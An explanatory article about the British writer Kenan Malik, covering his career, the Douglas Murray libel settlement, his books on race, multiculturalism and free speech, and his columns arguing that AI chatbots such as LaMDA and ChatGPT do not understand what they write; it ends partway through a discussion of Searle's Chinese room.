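# Kenan Malik: his career, his books and his columns on artificial intelligence

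## How did a neurobiology student become a newspaper columnist?

Kenan Malik is a British writer, lecturer and broadcaster, born in India in 1960, whose seven books deal mostly with race, multiculturalism, free speech and the history of moral thought. Since at least 2018 he has also written a regular column for the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. Most of the columns are about politics, but some are about artificial intelligence (AI). In those he argues that AI systems do not understand the language they produce, and that fear of superintelligent machines hides harm done by people. He came to the subject after years in far-left politics and at the BBC, and he has scientific training, which is unusual among political columnists.

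### Scientific training

Malik grew up in Manchester and went to the University of Sussex to study neurobiology, the science of how nerve cells and their circuits produce sensation, movement and behaviour. He then worked there as a research psychologist at the Centre for Research into Perception and Cognition.

After Sussex, he studied history and philosophy of science at Imperial College London. There he moved from doing research on the mind to asking what such research can establish, which is roughly the subject of his second book, *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000). Malik still lists the philosophy of mind and theories of human nature among his main academic interests in his website biography, along with the history of race and immigration.

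### Street politics and the Rushdie affair

During the 1980s Malik was an anti-racist activist in London. He names three campaigns on his website. One supported the Newham 7, a group of young Asian men whom police had arrested after clashes with white racists in east London. Another sought the truth about the death of Colin Roach, a young black man who died of a gunshot wound in Stoke Newington police station in 1983. The third, East London Workers Against Racism, ran street patrols, which Malik helped to organise, to protect Asian families from attack.

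He is vaguer about the parties, writing only of "various far left" organisations. They included the Socialist Workers Party and the Revolutionary Communist Party (RCP), a small group of Trotskyist origin. Malik wrote for the RCP's magazine, *Living Marxism*, and stood for Parliament twice. In the 1987 general election he was the Red Front's candidate in Nottingham East; the RCP had helped to form this electoral alliance. In 1992 he stood for the RCP in Birmingham Selly Oak and came last of six, with 84 votes, or 0.15% of the total. After the party dissolved, Malik continued to write for the magazine, by then called *LM*, and later for its online successor, *Spiked*.

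The Rushdie affair came between the two elections. In February 1989 Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran, called for the novelist Salman Rushdie to be killed, because he considered Rushdie's book *The Satanic Verses* blasphemous. Malik says the affair "helped transform my relationship with the left". He had assumed that people on the left were universalists, who believe that the same rights and moral standards apply to everyone, whatever their culture or ancestry. Now he saw many of them turning to multiculturalism, by which he means policies that manage people as members of cultural groups, and to identity politics, or politics organised around membership of a group such as a race, faith or nation.

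Malik was still standing as a candidate for a revolutionary communist party three years after Khomeini's decree, so the affair cannot have immediately ended his attachment to the far left. He objected to the parts of the left that he thought had abandoned universalism. The affair did shape his later campaigning, chiefly for free speech, secularism and scientific rationalism, and it gave him the subject of his best-known book.

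### Books, lectures and broadcasting

Malik's first book, *The Meaning of Race*, came out in 1996. *Strange Fruit* (2008), on the science and politics of race, was longlisted for the Royal Society's science book prize in 2009. *From Fatwa to Jihad* (2009), on the Rushdie affair and its aftermath, was shortlisted for the 2010 Orwell Prize for political writing. In 2013 he won a prize for political writing from the website 3 Quarks Daily for an essay on the idea of a "Christian Europe". He published *The Quest for a Moral Compass*, a history of ethics, in 2014 and *Not So Black and White*, a history of race, in 2023.

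Malik's biographies usually call him a "lecturer", meaning that he gives lectures, though in Britain the word can also be the title of a permanent university post. Apart from the early research job at Sussex, his known university positions were visiting ones. He was a visiting fellow at the University of Melbourne in 2003, and an undated author biography, openDemocracy's *Kenan Malik*, lists him as Visiting Senior Fellow in the University of Surrey's Department of Political, International and Policy Studies. It was probably written between 2009, when the newest book it lists appeared, and 2013, when his next came out. Another undated biography, 5x15's *Kenan Malik*, adds that he is a trustee of Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, and a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts.

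Universities continue to invite him to speak. Oxford's events calendar lists him as giving the annual Harrell-Bond Lecture in March 2025, on the politics of immigration and identity (OxTalks, *Kenan Malik*). That November he spoke in London on how ideas from the far-right fringe had entered mainstream debate, a talk Birkbeck, University of London, announced in *How racism reclaimed its identity* (2025).

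He reached a wider audience through radio than through lecturing. He presented *Night Waves*, BBC Radio 3's arts and ideas programme, and *Analysis*, a current-affairs documentary series on Radio 4. For many years he was also a panellist on Radio 4's *The Moral Maze*, in which regular panellists cross-examine invited witnesses about an ethical question in the news. He has since left the panel, according to his publisher's biography, Hurst Publishers' *Kenan Malik*.

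His television documentaries covered similar themes to his books. They include *Disunited Kingdom* (2003), *Let 'Em All In* (2005), *Britain's Tribal Tensions* (2006) and *Are Muslims Hated?*, which Index on Censorship shortlisted for a freedom of expression award in 2005. In a column about a far-right rally in London, Malik (2025) recalled making a film about multiculturalism for Channel 4 more than twenty years earlier. He had gone to Mixenden, a poor and very white district on the edge of Halifax in West Yorkshire, where a candidate of the far-right British National Party had just won a council seat. He does not name the film, but the date and subject would fit *Disunited Kingdom*.

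### The Observer column

Malik had a column in the New York Times before he had one in the Observer. Malik (2016) introduced a piece on free speech in Sri Lanka as his latest for the International New York Times, the paper's edition for readers abroad. In late 2017 a festival biography, Battle of Ideas' *Kenan Malik*, credited him with a column only in the New York Times and listed the Observer among more than a dozen publications that had printed his work. On his blog, Pandaemonium, Malik (2018) described an essay on Saudi Arabia, published on 26 August 2018, as "my Observer column this week". His regular Observer column therefore probably began between late 2017 and August 2018.

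Readers often mistake these pieces for Guardian columns because Guardian Media Group owned both the Observer and the daily Guardian until April 2025, and the two papers shared the Guardian's website. Malik wrote for the Observer, the Sunday paper, but his columns from that period appear online under the Guardian's name. The shared ownership is also why a Guardian company had to answer in court for the most serious error of his career as a columnist.

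### The Douglas Murray settlement

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and riots against immigrants and Muslims followed in many towns. Malik's column of 11 August discussed the causes of the riots. It opened by quoting Douglas Murray, an associate editor of the Spectator magazine and a persistent critic of mass immigration, who had spoken of the British soul "awakening and stirring with rage at what these people are doing". Maher (2025) explained the column's error in *Douglas Murray wins ‘substantial’ damages after Observer column error*, an article for the trade paper Press Gazette. Malik had written that Murray was speaking about the riots and that "these people" meant immigrants. But Murray had made the remark in late 2023, in an interview with the former Australian deputy prime minister John Anderson, about pro-Palestinian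 protesters at the time of Remembrance Sunday, when Britain commemorates its war dead.

Murray sued for libel, and the publisher, Guardian News and Media, settled. Its solicitor told the court in March 2025 that the company apologised "unreservedly", acknowledged that the allegations were false and had agreed to pay Murray substantial damages. Murray's counsel called the allegations "wholly untrue" and said they had caused him distress. The publisher also paid his costs, according to *Observer apologises to Douglas Murray*, a notice from 5RB, his barrister's chambers.

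Three days after the hearing, Malik (2025) gave his own account in *Statement on the Douglas Murray defamation case*. He accepted that he had been wrong and added his own apology, but wrote, "I did not deliberately lie or seek to deceive." He had worked from a short edited video posted on Anderson's website on 6 August 2024, in the week of the riots. Because of its timing and content, he took it for an extract from a forthcoming interview about the riots, and he did not know that a full version from the previous year existed. He wrote that he discovered the mistake late on the night before publication and rewrote the opening before the column went online, but the print edition had already gone to press. In the online text, he told readers that Murray's comment might sound like a response to the riots but dated from the year before. Maher dates the paper's correction to 17 August.

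The settlement established that the claim was false and that the publisher was responsible for it, but not what Malik had intended. The evidence on that question favours him. In the joint statement, Murray's side accepted that the edited clip gave "the misleading impression that Mr Murray was encouraging the riots". Malik also changed the text months before any lawsuit and, he maintains, before Murray or his lawyers had been in touch. He reports that the judge spoke of "a most unfortunate mistake" and noted the prompt steps to limit the damage.

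The charge of carelessness is harder to dismiss, because Malik had attributed support for a riot to a named man based on a clip whose source he had not traced. When a reader of his blog suggested that dislike of Murray had made him less careful, Malik replied that Murray's own supporters had read the clip in the same way, and he quoted Fraser Nelson, then editor of the Spectator. The quotation only partly supports him. Nelson did write that the clip made Murray seem to encourage the riots, but he was protesting that someone had cut up an old interview. He wrote this on 12 August, the day after Malik's column appeared, so the true date of the interview was evidently not hard to find.

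### After the sale

Malik's next column, on the neglect of class in arguments about the justice system, came out on 16 March 2025, within a week of the hearing. The Observer was then about to pass to Tortoise Media, a news company founded by James Harding, who had edited the Times and run BBC News. Ponsford reported in *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* (2025) that Guardian Media Group would publish its last edition on Easter Sunday, 20 April, and that about 40 staff and 20 freelances on contract were expected to move to the new owner. Tortoise chose to end the contract of Cadwalladr, a freelance investigative journalist who had criticised the deal in public. Ponsford reported in *Observer confirms departure of editor Lucy Rock* (2025) that Harding was editor in chief by December, when the paper confirmed that its print editor had left.

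For Malik's readers, the main change was where to find his columns. Tortoise built a new Observer website, and the move was not entirely smooth. John Naughton, who writes the paper's technology column, explained in *Catching up…* that his pieces had accidentally dropped out of the online edition. Malik changed how he posted on his blog in the same week that the paper changed owners. Up to 20 April 2025, Malik (2025) presented each post as that week's Observer column. From 27 April, he posted only the opening and sent readers to the Observer for the rest.

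He kept writing at the same pace under the new owner. The blog lists an Observer essay for each of the fifteen weeks from early July to mid-October 2025, on subjects including Frantz Fanon, mass deportation, opera and, in August, the value of knowledge in an age of AI. On 21 December, in *When free speech becomes weaponised and tribal, everybody loses*, Malik (2025) wrote about the arrest of protesters for chanting "globalise the intifada".

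His biographies describe the job in different ways. Engelsberg Ideas' undated *Kenan Malik* calls him a "contributing columnist", which suggests occasional work, but by 2025 he was writing weekly essays. The biography on his own website is out of date, since it still gives his 2014 history of ethics as his last book. It also describes him as an occasional columnist for the New York Times and the Swedish daily Göteborgs-Posten. George Mason University's *The Gramscians of the New Right* (2026), the notice of an online lecture he gave that February, repeats this description almost word for word. University of Edinburgh's *Kenan Malik Event* (2026) is better evidence for that year. It introduces him as the writer of a weekly column for the Observer, and concerns a lecture on class, race and identity in modern Britain that he gave eight days before the online one.

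## What do his books argue about race, multiculturalism and free speech?

In *The Meaning of Race* (1996), Malik set out to explain how European society could produce the theory that humanity consists of unequal races in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, just when many Europeans were declaring that all people are equal. He returned to the question in *Not So Black and White* (2023).

### Race as a modern idea

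Malik accepts that premodern Europe was full of prejudice, but he thinks inequality needed no special justification while nearly everyone took rank for granted. It came to need one after the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that appealed to reason and a common human nature, because states now proclaimed equality while keeping slaves, colonies and a destitute working class. Malik (2023), in a talk on *Not So Black and White*, argued that the idea of race explained away this contradiction. If some people were unequal by nature, a society could deny them liberty and still profess to believe in it. He summarized the argument as "Racism gave birth to race." In his account, Europeans classed Africans as an inferior race to justify having enslaved them, and did not enslave them because they were black.

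Much of Malik's evidence that race is not a simple record of visible differences concerns white Europeans. In 1857 the French physician Philippe Buchez lectured that workers and the rural poor had formed "races" inside France that ranked below "the most inferior savage races". A London newspaper, the Saturday Review, called the poor of Bethnal Green "a race of whom we know nothing". Malik insists that these writers meant the word literally. In his account, race came to mean mainly skin colour only in the early twentieth century, once workers had the vote and the scramble for colonies had made racial thinking popular.

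*The Meaning of Race* also attacked part of the academic left. In *Universalism and difference in discourses of race*, an essay adapted from the book, Malik (2000) criticised the sociologist Stuart Hall and the literary critic Edward Said, who both held that Western thinkers had defined the West against an inferior "Other" and passed off European standards as universal. Malik replies that this oversimplifies history. Said dated the West's distorted picture of the East from the late eighteenth century but also found it in Greek tragedy, and Malik says it cannot be both a product of the Enlightenment and two thousand years older. He prefers the reading of *Othello* by the Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James, who thought Othello's trouble in Venice was that he is a foreigner. James wrote that the play would be essentially the same if every mention of Othello's skin were removed.

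Some reviewers thought Malik was too kind to the Enlightenment. The philosopher Ian Hacking, writing in New Scientist in 2008, pointed to the Code Noir, Louis XIV's 1685 rules for slaves and masters in the French West Indies. This example does little to weaken Malik's argument, because the code came before the racial theories, roughly as one would expect from his account. The political philosopher John Gray raised a harder objection in the Independent. He asked why the racial theorists should not count as Enlightenment thinkers, since they believed in science and progress, as Malik himself had conceded.

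In *The Making of the Idea of Race*, Malik answers that nineteenth-century writers turned an inherited discussion of human variety into an obsession with racial difference. In his 2023 talk, he also distinguished Locke, Hume, Voltaire and Jefferson, who were willing to restrict equality to some people, from radicals such as Diderot and d'Holbach, who demanded it for all. That distinction supports much of Gray's point, because most of the famous names belong to the group willing to restrict equality.

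### Both sides of the race debate

*Strange Fruit: Why Both Sides Are Wrong in the Race Debate* (2008) criticizes two groups. The first is scientists who call themselves race realists and hold that human populations differ enough genetically to count as races. The second is antiracists who reject biological race but, in Malik's view, have come to treat cultures as if they were races, each with its own inherited character and its own version of the truth.

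Malik argues against the race realists that nature does not determine where one race ends and another begins. One measure of genetic distance would divide people into just two races, sub-Saharan Africans and everyone else. One study put Norwegians, Armenians, Ashkenazi Jews and most Ethiopians in a single cluster. Sickle cell disease, supposedly a "black" illness, occurs where malaria has been common, including southern Europe, Turkey and India.

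The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel disagreed with Malik in Prospect magazine. When researchers sort people by large numbers of genetic markers, he wrote, they get groups much like the traditional races, and biologists who found such clusters in another species would happily call them races or sub-species. He called saying "group" instead "an act of self-denial". But Pagel accepts that there are no sharp boundaries between the groups and no evidence that they differ in the genes behind intelligence, and Malik accepts that populations differ genetically. They disagree about whether to call the groups races when their boundaries are blurred and could be drawn in several other ways. Malik does allow doctors to use race as a rough guide. He defended this use for BiDil, a heart drug that the American regulator approved for African Americans in 2005, as a stopgap until researchers could find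 out why it worked better in some patients.

Malik begins his criticism of the antiracists with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who said in 2007 that Africans were less intelligent than "us". Malik thinks Watson was factually wrong, but he was also struck by a reply from the Ghanaian writer Cameron Duodu, who described Africans as a people torn between an "inherited, ancient culture" and a "modern, imported one". In Malik's view, this reply only replaces biology with culture and makes Africans seem as alien to modern life as Watson's claim did.

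He sees the same habit in the case of Kennewick Man, a skeleton about 9,000 years old found in Washington state in 1996. The US Army Corps of Engineers decided to give it to the Umatilla tribe for reburial, and anthropologists sued to keep it for research. In Malik's view, the decision rooted culture in ancestry and gave one group a veto over knowledge that belonged to everyone. The tribes reburied the bones in 2017, after DNA analysis linked them to living Native Americans.

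### From the Rushdie affair to the London bombings

*From Fatwa to Jihad* (2009) tries to explain why an old acquaintance of Malik's, a former Trotskyist whom he calls Hassan, joined the Muslims who burned *The Satanic Verses* in Bradford. In January 1989, a month before Khomeini's decree, about a thousand Muslims marched through the city and burned a copy of the novel outside a police station. Malik had organised anti-racist protests there three years earlier. When he returned, he met Hassan, who had joined the book-burners to "defend our dignity as Muslims".

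Malik argues that theology played little part in the rise of political Islam among young British Muslims. Through the 1970s and early 1980s, he says, Asian and Caribbean activists fought racism together, and many, including Malik, called themselves black as a political label. To calm the anger over racism, local councils funded projects by ethnicity and faith and dealt with minorities through "community leaders", who were often self-appointed and religiously conservative. Young people who had given up on the left and found their parents' generation too timid took up a political Islam that bore little relation to the faith they knew at home. Meanwhile, Iran and Saudi Arabia had been funding British organisations as they competed for leadership of the Muslim world, and their rivalry turned a local protest into an international one. Malik places the four men who bombed London's transport system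 in July 2005 at the end of this process.

The affair also changed how liberals thought about giving offence. In 1989 Rushdie's publishers stood by him despite death threats, and his Norwegian publisher, William Nygaard, did not back down even after a gunman shot him. By 2005, when a Danish newspaper printed cartoons of Muhammad, many who had defended Rushdie thought it wrong to offend a faith. Malik calls this the internalisation of the fatwa. He thinks avoiding offence failed even to keep the peace, because "the fear of giving offence has simply made it easier to take offence". In 2017 he added an afterword on the murders at the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and on what he sees as mistaken theories of how people become jihadists.

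Insiya Poonawala, reviewing the book for the Indian newspaper the Telegraph, found the line Malik draws from Bradford to the bombings "too linear and deterministic". Arun Kundnani of the Institute of Race Relations, a British anti-racist research body, was much harsher in *Kenan Malik: journey of an ex-anti-racist*. Malik had written that racist incidents were now so rare that each made national headlines, and he had counted 49 racist murders in the ten years from 1978. Kundnani replied that his institute had recorded 68 deaths with a known or suspected racist element in the ten years from 1998. The totals are not strictly comparable, since one includes suspected cases, but they hardly support the claim about headlines. Kundnani also pointed out that Malik explains Hassan's turn to Islamism partly by his anger at racism, but will not consider the same explanation for young Muslims twenty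 years later. In 2012 Malik put the matter more carefully, saying that racism and racist attacks had not disappeared, though the open and vicious bigotry of his youth had largely faded.

### Diversity as lived, multiculturalism as policy

Unlike many critics of multiculturalism, Malik is not a critic of immigration. Much of his writing on the subject rests on a distinction between two meanings of the word. In a lecture reprinted by South Asia Citizens Wire, he complained that people use "multiculturalism" for both the experience of living in a mixed, open and cosmopolitan society, which he welcomes, and a political process for managing that diversity, which he rejects. He developed this argument in a short book, *Multiculturalism and its Discontents* (2013).

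Malik (2015), in *The Failure of Multiculturalism*, describes multicultural policy as a way of constraining diversity. He argues that officials accept that society is diverse but treat each minority as uniform. They put people into groups such as "a singular, homogeneous Muslim community" and define their needs and rights accordingly. This overlooks people who differ from the rest of their group, such as a secular Muslim or a daughter who disagrees with the elders.

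His main British example is Birmingham, where Black and Asian youths fought the police side by side in 1985. In October 2005, after a rumour that Asian men had raped a Jamaican girl, Black and Asian residents of the same area fought each other, and a young Black man died. In *What Is Wrong with Multiculturalism Part 2*, Malik (2012) largely blames the council, which responded to the first riot by creating nine "Umbrella Groups", based on ethnicity and faith, to speak for their communities. In his account, these communities then competed with each other for influence and money. The mechanism is plausible, but the case illustrates his theory better than it proves it, because it covers only one city and much else could have changed in twenty years.

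Tariq Modood, a sociologist at the University of Bristol and one of the best-known defenders of multiculturalism, also treats it as a matter of policy. openDemocracy quotes his definition, "the political accommodation of post-immigration minorities". Malik and multiculturalism's defenders disagree about whether such accommodation is just. Its defenders argue that treating everyone identically is not enough, because society already singles out some groups. The Fabian Society's *Whatever happened to multiculturalism?* argues that individual rights and "equality understood as sameness" cannot deliver equality where people differ, so the state must actively include marginalised groups. Malik replies that the state then has to decide who speaks for a group, and that it usually picks the conservatives. In a 2023 conversation, Modood, Parekh and colleagues noted that multicultural policies had "proved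 more resilient than many had thought".

Malik has also had to distance himself from other opponents of multicultural policy. Douglas Murray, the commentator who later sued over Malik's column, had praised *From Fatwa to Jihad* in 2009. In *No Offence*, he thought the phrase about internalising the fatwa was brilliant. Two years later the two clashed on *The Moral Maze*. In *Still a Critic of Multiculturalism*, Malik (2011) recalled asking Murray whether his real target was Muslims rather than multiculturalism, and why he did not see them as citizens. Malik wrote that Murray was sorting people into ethnic and religious categories, just as he accused multiculturalists of doing.

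### The case against banning hate speech

Malik (2012), in *Why Hate Speech Should Not Be Banned*, would let the law restrict speech for its effects but never for its content alone. It could do so only when the speaker directly incites an act that could physically harm someone, intends that act, and puts the victim in imminent danger. If a bystander urges a doorman to turn away customers from a minority and the doorman does so, Malik holds that the doorman and the bar have broken the law but the bystander has not. He would legalise Holocaust denial in Germany, and he opposes longer sentences for murderers with racist motives because he thinks the extra years punish a thought.

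The test rests on Malik's view of responsibility. He says those who want bans imagine that listeners respond to words like automata, "but people are not like robots". They think about what they hear and then decide what to do, so a racist who turns talk into violence is responsible for it himself. Malik also argues from Britain's experience. It outlawed incitement to racial hatred in 1965, and he reckons the decade that followed was probably the most racist in its history. Michael X, a Trinidadian Black Power activist, was among those convicted under the law in 1967 and was sentenced to twelve months in prison.

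The political theorist Brian Carey challenged him, and Malik published the exchange as *Am I Wrong About Hate Speech Bans?* (2015). Carey asked why danger must be imminent, since a delayed harm is no smaller. He added that racism after 1965 shows only that the law was not enough to stop it, and nobody had claimed it would be. Malik replied that if remote harm is enough, the state could ban the Bible, the Qur'an and Marx, all of which have inspired killers. He rejected the objection that their authors meant no harm, saying that Carey's argument depended on the harm itself. But Carey had written that defenders of these laws want to restrict only people who intend to incite hatred. Malik's case is stronger when he says that inciting violence means taking part in a particular act, while inciting hatred means spreading a belief, and that governments have steadily stretched words such as "hatred"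 and "incitement". He said less about the evidence from Britain, beyond citing research which suggests that bans push prejudice into private.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron focuses on the people hate speech targets rather than those it might incite. According to the University of Oxford's *The Harm in Hate Speech*, he argues that defaming a minority attacks its members' dignity and undermines a public good that the law should protect. Waldron would not restrict speech that is merely offensive, including newspaper cartoons of religious leaders, so he and Malik could agree about the Danish cartoons. But Malik's point about human agency does not refute Waldron's argument, which does not assume that listeners respond automatically to what they hear. Malik would have to rely on his practical objections that hate speech laws do not protect minorities and that the state uses them against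 dissenters.

### Race, class and identity politics

In *Not So Black and White* Malik adds a history of the people who fought racism. He argues that for most of that history, the great radical movements appealed to rights that belonged to everybody. His chief example is the Haitian Revolution. In 1789 French revolutionaries proclaimed the Rights of Man, but their National Assembly exempted the colonies. Two years later the slaves of Saint-Domingue, a French colony in the Caribbean, rose up. Over the next twelve years they forced France to abolish slavery and founded an independent state.

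In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved Africans and their descendants demanded that universal rights apply to everyone, while the Europeans who had proclaimed those rights tried to limit them. Malik uses this history to argue against both admirers of the Enlightenment, who claim universal rights as Europe's gift to the world, and some of its critics, who dismiss them as "white" ideas.

Malik also finds early forms of identity politics in Marcus Garvey, the Jamaican black nationalist who opposed "race-mixing", and in Léopold Senghor, later president of Senegal, who thought Europeans reasoned analytically and Africans by intuition. Such views were marginal until after the Second World War. Malik argues that they spread partly because colonialism had discredited Europe's ideals and the Holocaust had discredited the idea of race. Anthropologists in the tradition of Franz Boas offered culture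 in place of race, treating each person as a member of a distinct people with a fixed heritage. Most important, he thinks, trade unions and mass movements declined from the 1970s onwards, and people who no longer expected to change society took refuge in their identities.

Malik applies this argument to a strike by sanitation workers in New Orleans, who walked out in May 2020 over low pay and a lack of safety equipment. Nearly all the workers were black, and the city had given the contract to a black-owned firm as part of its antiracist drive. They stayed out through the summer of the Black Lives Matter protests and went back in September having gained almost nothing. Malik concludes that talk of a common black interest helps the employers.

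He makes a similar case against the idea of white privilege. One study he cites found that in 2017 white Americans who had dropped out of high school were in prison at about fifteen times the rate of black Americans with degrees. That comparison shows how much class matters, but it doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because the two groups differ in both. To argue that race matters little, he relies on studies that found little difference between black and white imprisonment rates at the same income. When critics accuse him of reducing race to class, he answers that most black and Asian people in Britain, and most African Americans, are working class, so an antiracism that ignores class ignores most of the people who suffer racism. He also warns that the far right has adopted the language of identity and now presents hostility to migrants as a defence of "white identity".

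Reviewers found much of this persuasive but not all of it new. UnHerd said that his claims about the modern invention of race "aren't news" but praised the evidence he had gathered for them. Marxist Left Review argued that he had largely restated the Marxist account of racism's roots in capitalism and the slave trade.

### People make their own history

*The Quest for a Moral Compass* (2014) applies a similar outlook to ethics. Malik follows moral thought from ancient Greece to the present, including in India, China and the Islamic world. He argues that people have to create their own values by living together and debating how to live, and that neither God nor science can provide those values for them.

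All these books rest on a belief that Malik stated in his 2000 essay, that "humankind can rationally transform society through the agency of its own efforts". In *Strange Fruit* he accuses both biological and cultural determinists of losing sight of it: "All animals have an evolutionary past. Only humans make history." He thinks this does practical harm, because people who believe that their divisions are fixed stop demanding equality and ask for recognition of their differences instead. He therefore calls the philosophy of difference "the politics of defeat".

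Gray sees Malik's belief in progress as simply an article of faith. Malik can point to cases such as Haiti and the British cotton workers who sided with the slaves of the American South during the Civil War, though their own livelihoods depended on slave-grown cotton. These cases show that solidarity across racial lines has been possible. They are weaker evidence that it can be rebuilt now, since Malik himself says the unions and movements that once organised it have lost most of their power.

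## What does he think separates humans from machines?

Malik worked out his answer in *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000), a history and critique of the sciences of human nature. He took the core of his argument about chatbots in his Observer column two decades later from that book.

### Neither beast nor zombie

"Man" in the title is humanity as Malik sees it, conscious and able to choose. The beast and the zombie stand for two views of humanity he considers mistaken. The first is that humans are animals like any other and that evolution explains what they do, and the second is that the mind is a machine. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. In *Man, Beast, and Zombie*, a review of the book, Harris quotes Malik's definition of a zombie as a being that seems normal and alert but is "not conscious at all, but is rather some sort of automaton".

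Malik's main target among theories that treat humans as beasts is evolutionary psychology. Its supporters hold that natural selection gave the mind a set of specialised modules, each suited to some problem of Stone Age life. Malik thinks nobody knows enough about that life to test the claim, and that modern hunter-gatherers are a poor guide to it. He also finds the reasoning circular, because the theorists present as a discovery what they assumed at the start. The geneticist Gabriel Dover, in Times Higher Education's *Agonising nature of humans* (2001), quotes Malik's parody of it: whatever has content must be biological, so it must have evolved, so it must be modular, and so it must be innate. Malik accepts Darwinism as an account of other species. Campbell (2000), in *Man, Beast and Zombie*, noted that Malik thought the gene-centred version of it was broadly right and failed only when applied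 to human affairs.

His case against the zombie concerns the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is the processing of symbols and that the mind is a kind of software running on the brain. His first objection is that the theory leaves out consciousness. In *Materialism, mechanism and the human mind*, published in New Humanist in 2001, he criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said he was as certain of his own sentience as of anything, yet thought science could explain how the mind works without explaining sentience. Malik borrowed a reply from the neuroscientist Raymond Tallis, who compared this to "trying to build a house by starting at the second floor".

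His second objection, which matters more for the later columns, is that the theory wrongly places the mind inside the individual head. Murphy (2016), in *Kenan Malik's Extended Mind*, summarises the relevant chapter in three steps: language structures the human mind, language is public, and therefore the mind is public too. Malik's example comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many people have separate ideas of "ash" and "elm" but could not tell the two trees apart. They can still talk about elms, because others in their society, such as gardeners and botanists, know which trees are which. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on people other than the speaker. Murphy thinks this argument fails against its target, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that each brain has an inborn language of thought. Fodor could accept that using a language takes a community and still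 say that the machinery for it is in the head.

### Humans as subjects

Malik thinks humans are both objects, which natural forces act upon, and subjects, who act for reasons. A swallow flies south without wondering why Africa is warmer, but people ask questions of no use to their survival and set themselves goals that evolution did not give them. Natural science can find the causes of behaviour, but Malik thinks that explaining a person's reasons also takes history, philosophy and the social sciences.

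He insists that none of this is mystical. He accepts that only physical stuff exists, and denies only that natural science can explain everything made of it. He calls the view he rejects mechanism, to distinguish it from materialism. In *Hey scientist, we're special, so get used to it*, Malik (2000) gave the example of NATO, which has a headquarters in Brussels but is not the same thing as the building or the people in it. NATO still exists, since it bombed Yugoslavia. Malik says such things exist as relationships and not as physical stuff, and he says much the same about minds. In a passage from the book quoted in *Turing Test* (Reeves, 2014), he describes an individual's mind as "a set of relationships" between that person and "the social, cultural and historical networks he inhabits".

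Reviewers disagreed sharply about this argument. In *Against Dr Panglum* (Prospect, 2001), Tallis called the book rigorously argued, though he had written several books on the same side. Campbell thought the argument implied a form of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate, despite Malik's denials. Jeremy Stangroom replied to the New Humanist essay in *There is Something Wrong With Humanism* (Butterflies and Wheels), complaining that Malik had merely asserted that mechanistic science could not explain consciousness and will. Stangroom thought it was too early to rule out such an explanation, and suspected that Malik did so because it would be unwelcome to a humanist.

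Stangroom has a point about the essay. Malik's NATO example shows that relationships between physical things can have effects of their own, but it doesn't support his further claim that human beings are the only physical entities whose interactions produce such effects.

Malik also blamed the popularity of mechanism on politics. After a century of slaughter, he argued, people had lost confidence in human beings and were ready to hear that they were animals or machines. In *Losing both soul and self*, a hostile review in the Spectator, Lawson-Tancred (2000) saw nothing anti-humanist in research on thinking machines. He thought it had shown "just how cheap rationality is", because simple deduction can go on in almost any sufficiently complex structure. He believed human uniqueness lay in recognising patterns, which computers then did badly but now do extremely well. Malik had instead distinguished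 humans from machines by consciousness and social life, where test scores are much harder to interpret.

### Three machines, one argument

He first applied the idea to AI in the Observer in June 2018, after IBM's Project Debater had taken on human opponents in San Francisco, including a former Israeli national debating champion. The program built speeches from a library of hundreds of millions of articles and some ready-made arguments. It once ended a sentence with the word "voiceover", probably because it had lifted the sentence from a video transcript. In *Debating Humans and Machines*, Malik (2018) called the program a remarkable achievement but said that a computer only manipulates symbols, whose meaning is irrelevant to it. He acknowledged that a program can link "cat" to "animal", "four legs" and "miaow" in what programmers call a semantic network, but argued that relating one word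 to another "doesn't tell you what either means".

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and should be treated with the courtesy due to any sentient being. LaMDA was a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text by training on vast amounts of it. Google suspended Lemoine for publishing his conversations with the program. When he had asked LaMDA what gave it joy, it had answered, "Spending time with friends and family in happy and uplifting company." In *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues*, Malik (2022) asked in what sense LaMDA had ever spent time with a family. He wrote that the sentence was meaningful to the people who read it but not to the program that produced it. He pointed out that Lemoine had said he based his opinion on religious belief, and he compared attributing sentience to software with the ancient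 habit of finding spirits in the wind and the sea.

ChatGPT came out that November. Malik asked it to write, in his style, the opening paragraph of an article sceptical about ChatGPT, and used the result to open his column of 11 December. He did not tell readers until the second paragraph that ChatGPT had written the first. In *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, Malik (2022) found the prose stolid but the attempt impressive. He then listed some of the chatbot's mistakes and repeated his argument about symbols in almost the same words he had used about Project Debater.

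Malik reused his paragraph about Project Debater for ChatGPT with two small changes. The program now followed rules "or" recognised statistical patterns, and humans were now "embodied and embedded in the world" as well as social. The first change was overdue. Engineers write the training procedure that sets a language model's billions of internal values, but nobody writes the rules by which the model chooses its words. Project Debater and ChatGPT work very differently, so the reuse of nearly the same paragraph shows how little Malik's argument depends on how a machine works.

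Malik does not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer turns strings of symbols into other strings, by following rules or by finding patterns.
2. Neither the rules nor the patterns determine what the symbols mean. In the terms Malik uses, the machine has syntax, the arrangement of symbols, without semantics, their meaning.
3. Humans get meaning from living, as creatures with bodies, among others who think, feel and talk.
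4. A language model has no such life.
5. So it does not understand what it writes.

The conclusion does not follow, because in the third step Malik says only where human meaning comes from. To rule out meaning in machines, he also needs to show that meaning can come from nowhere else, and he doesn't argue for that in the columns.

### The Chinese room

The first two steps closely resemble a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the answers the rules prescribe, and the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so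 running a program can never be enough for understanding. He concluded that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains.

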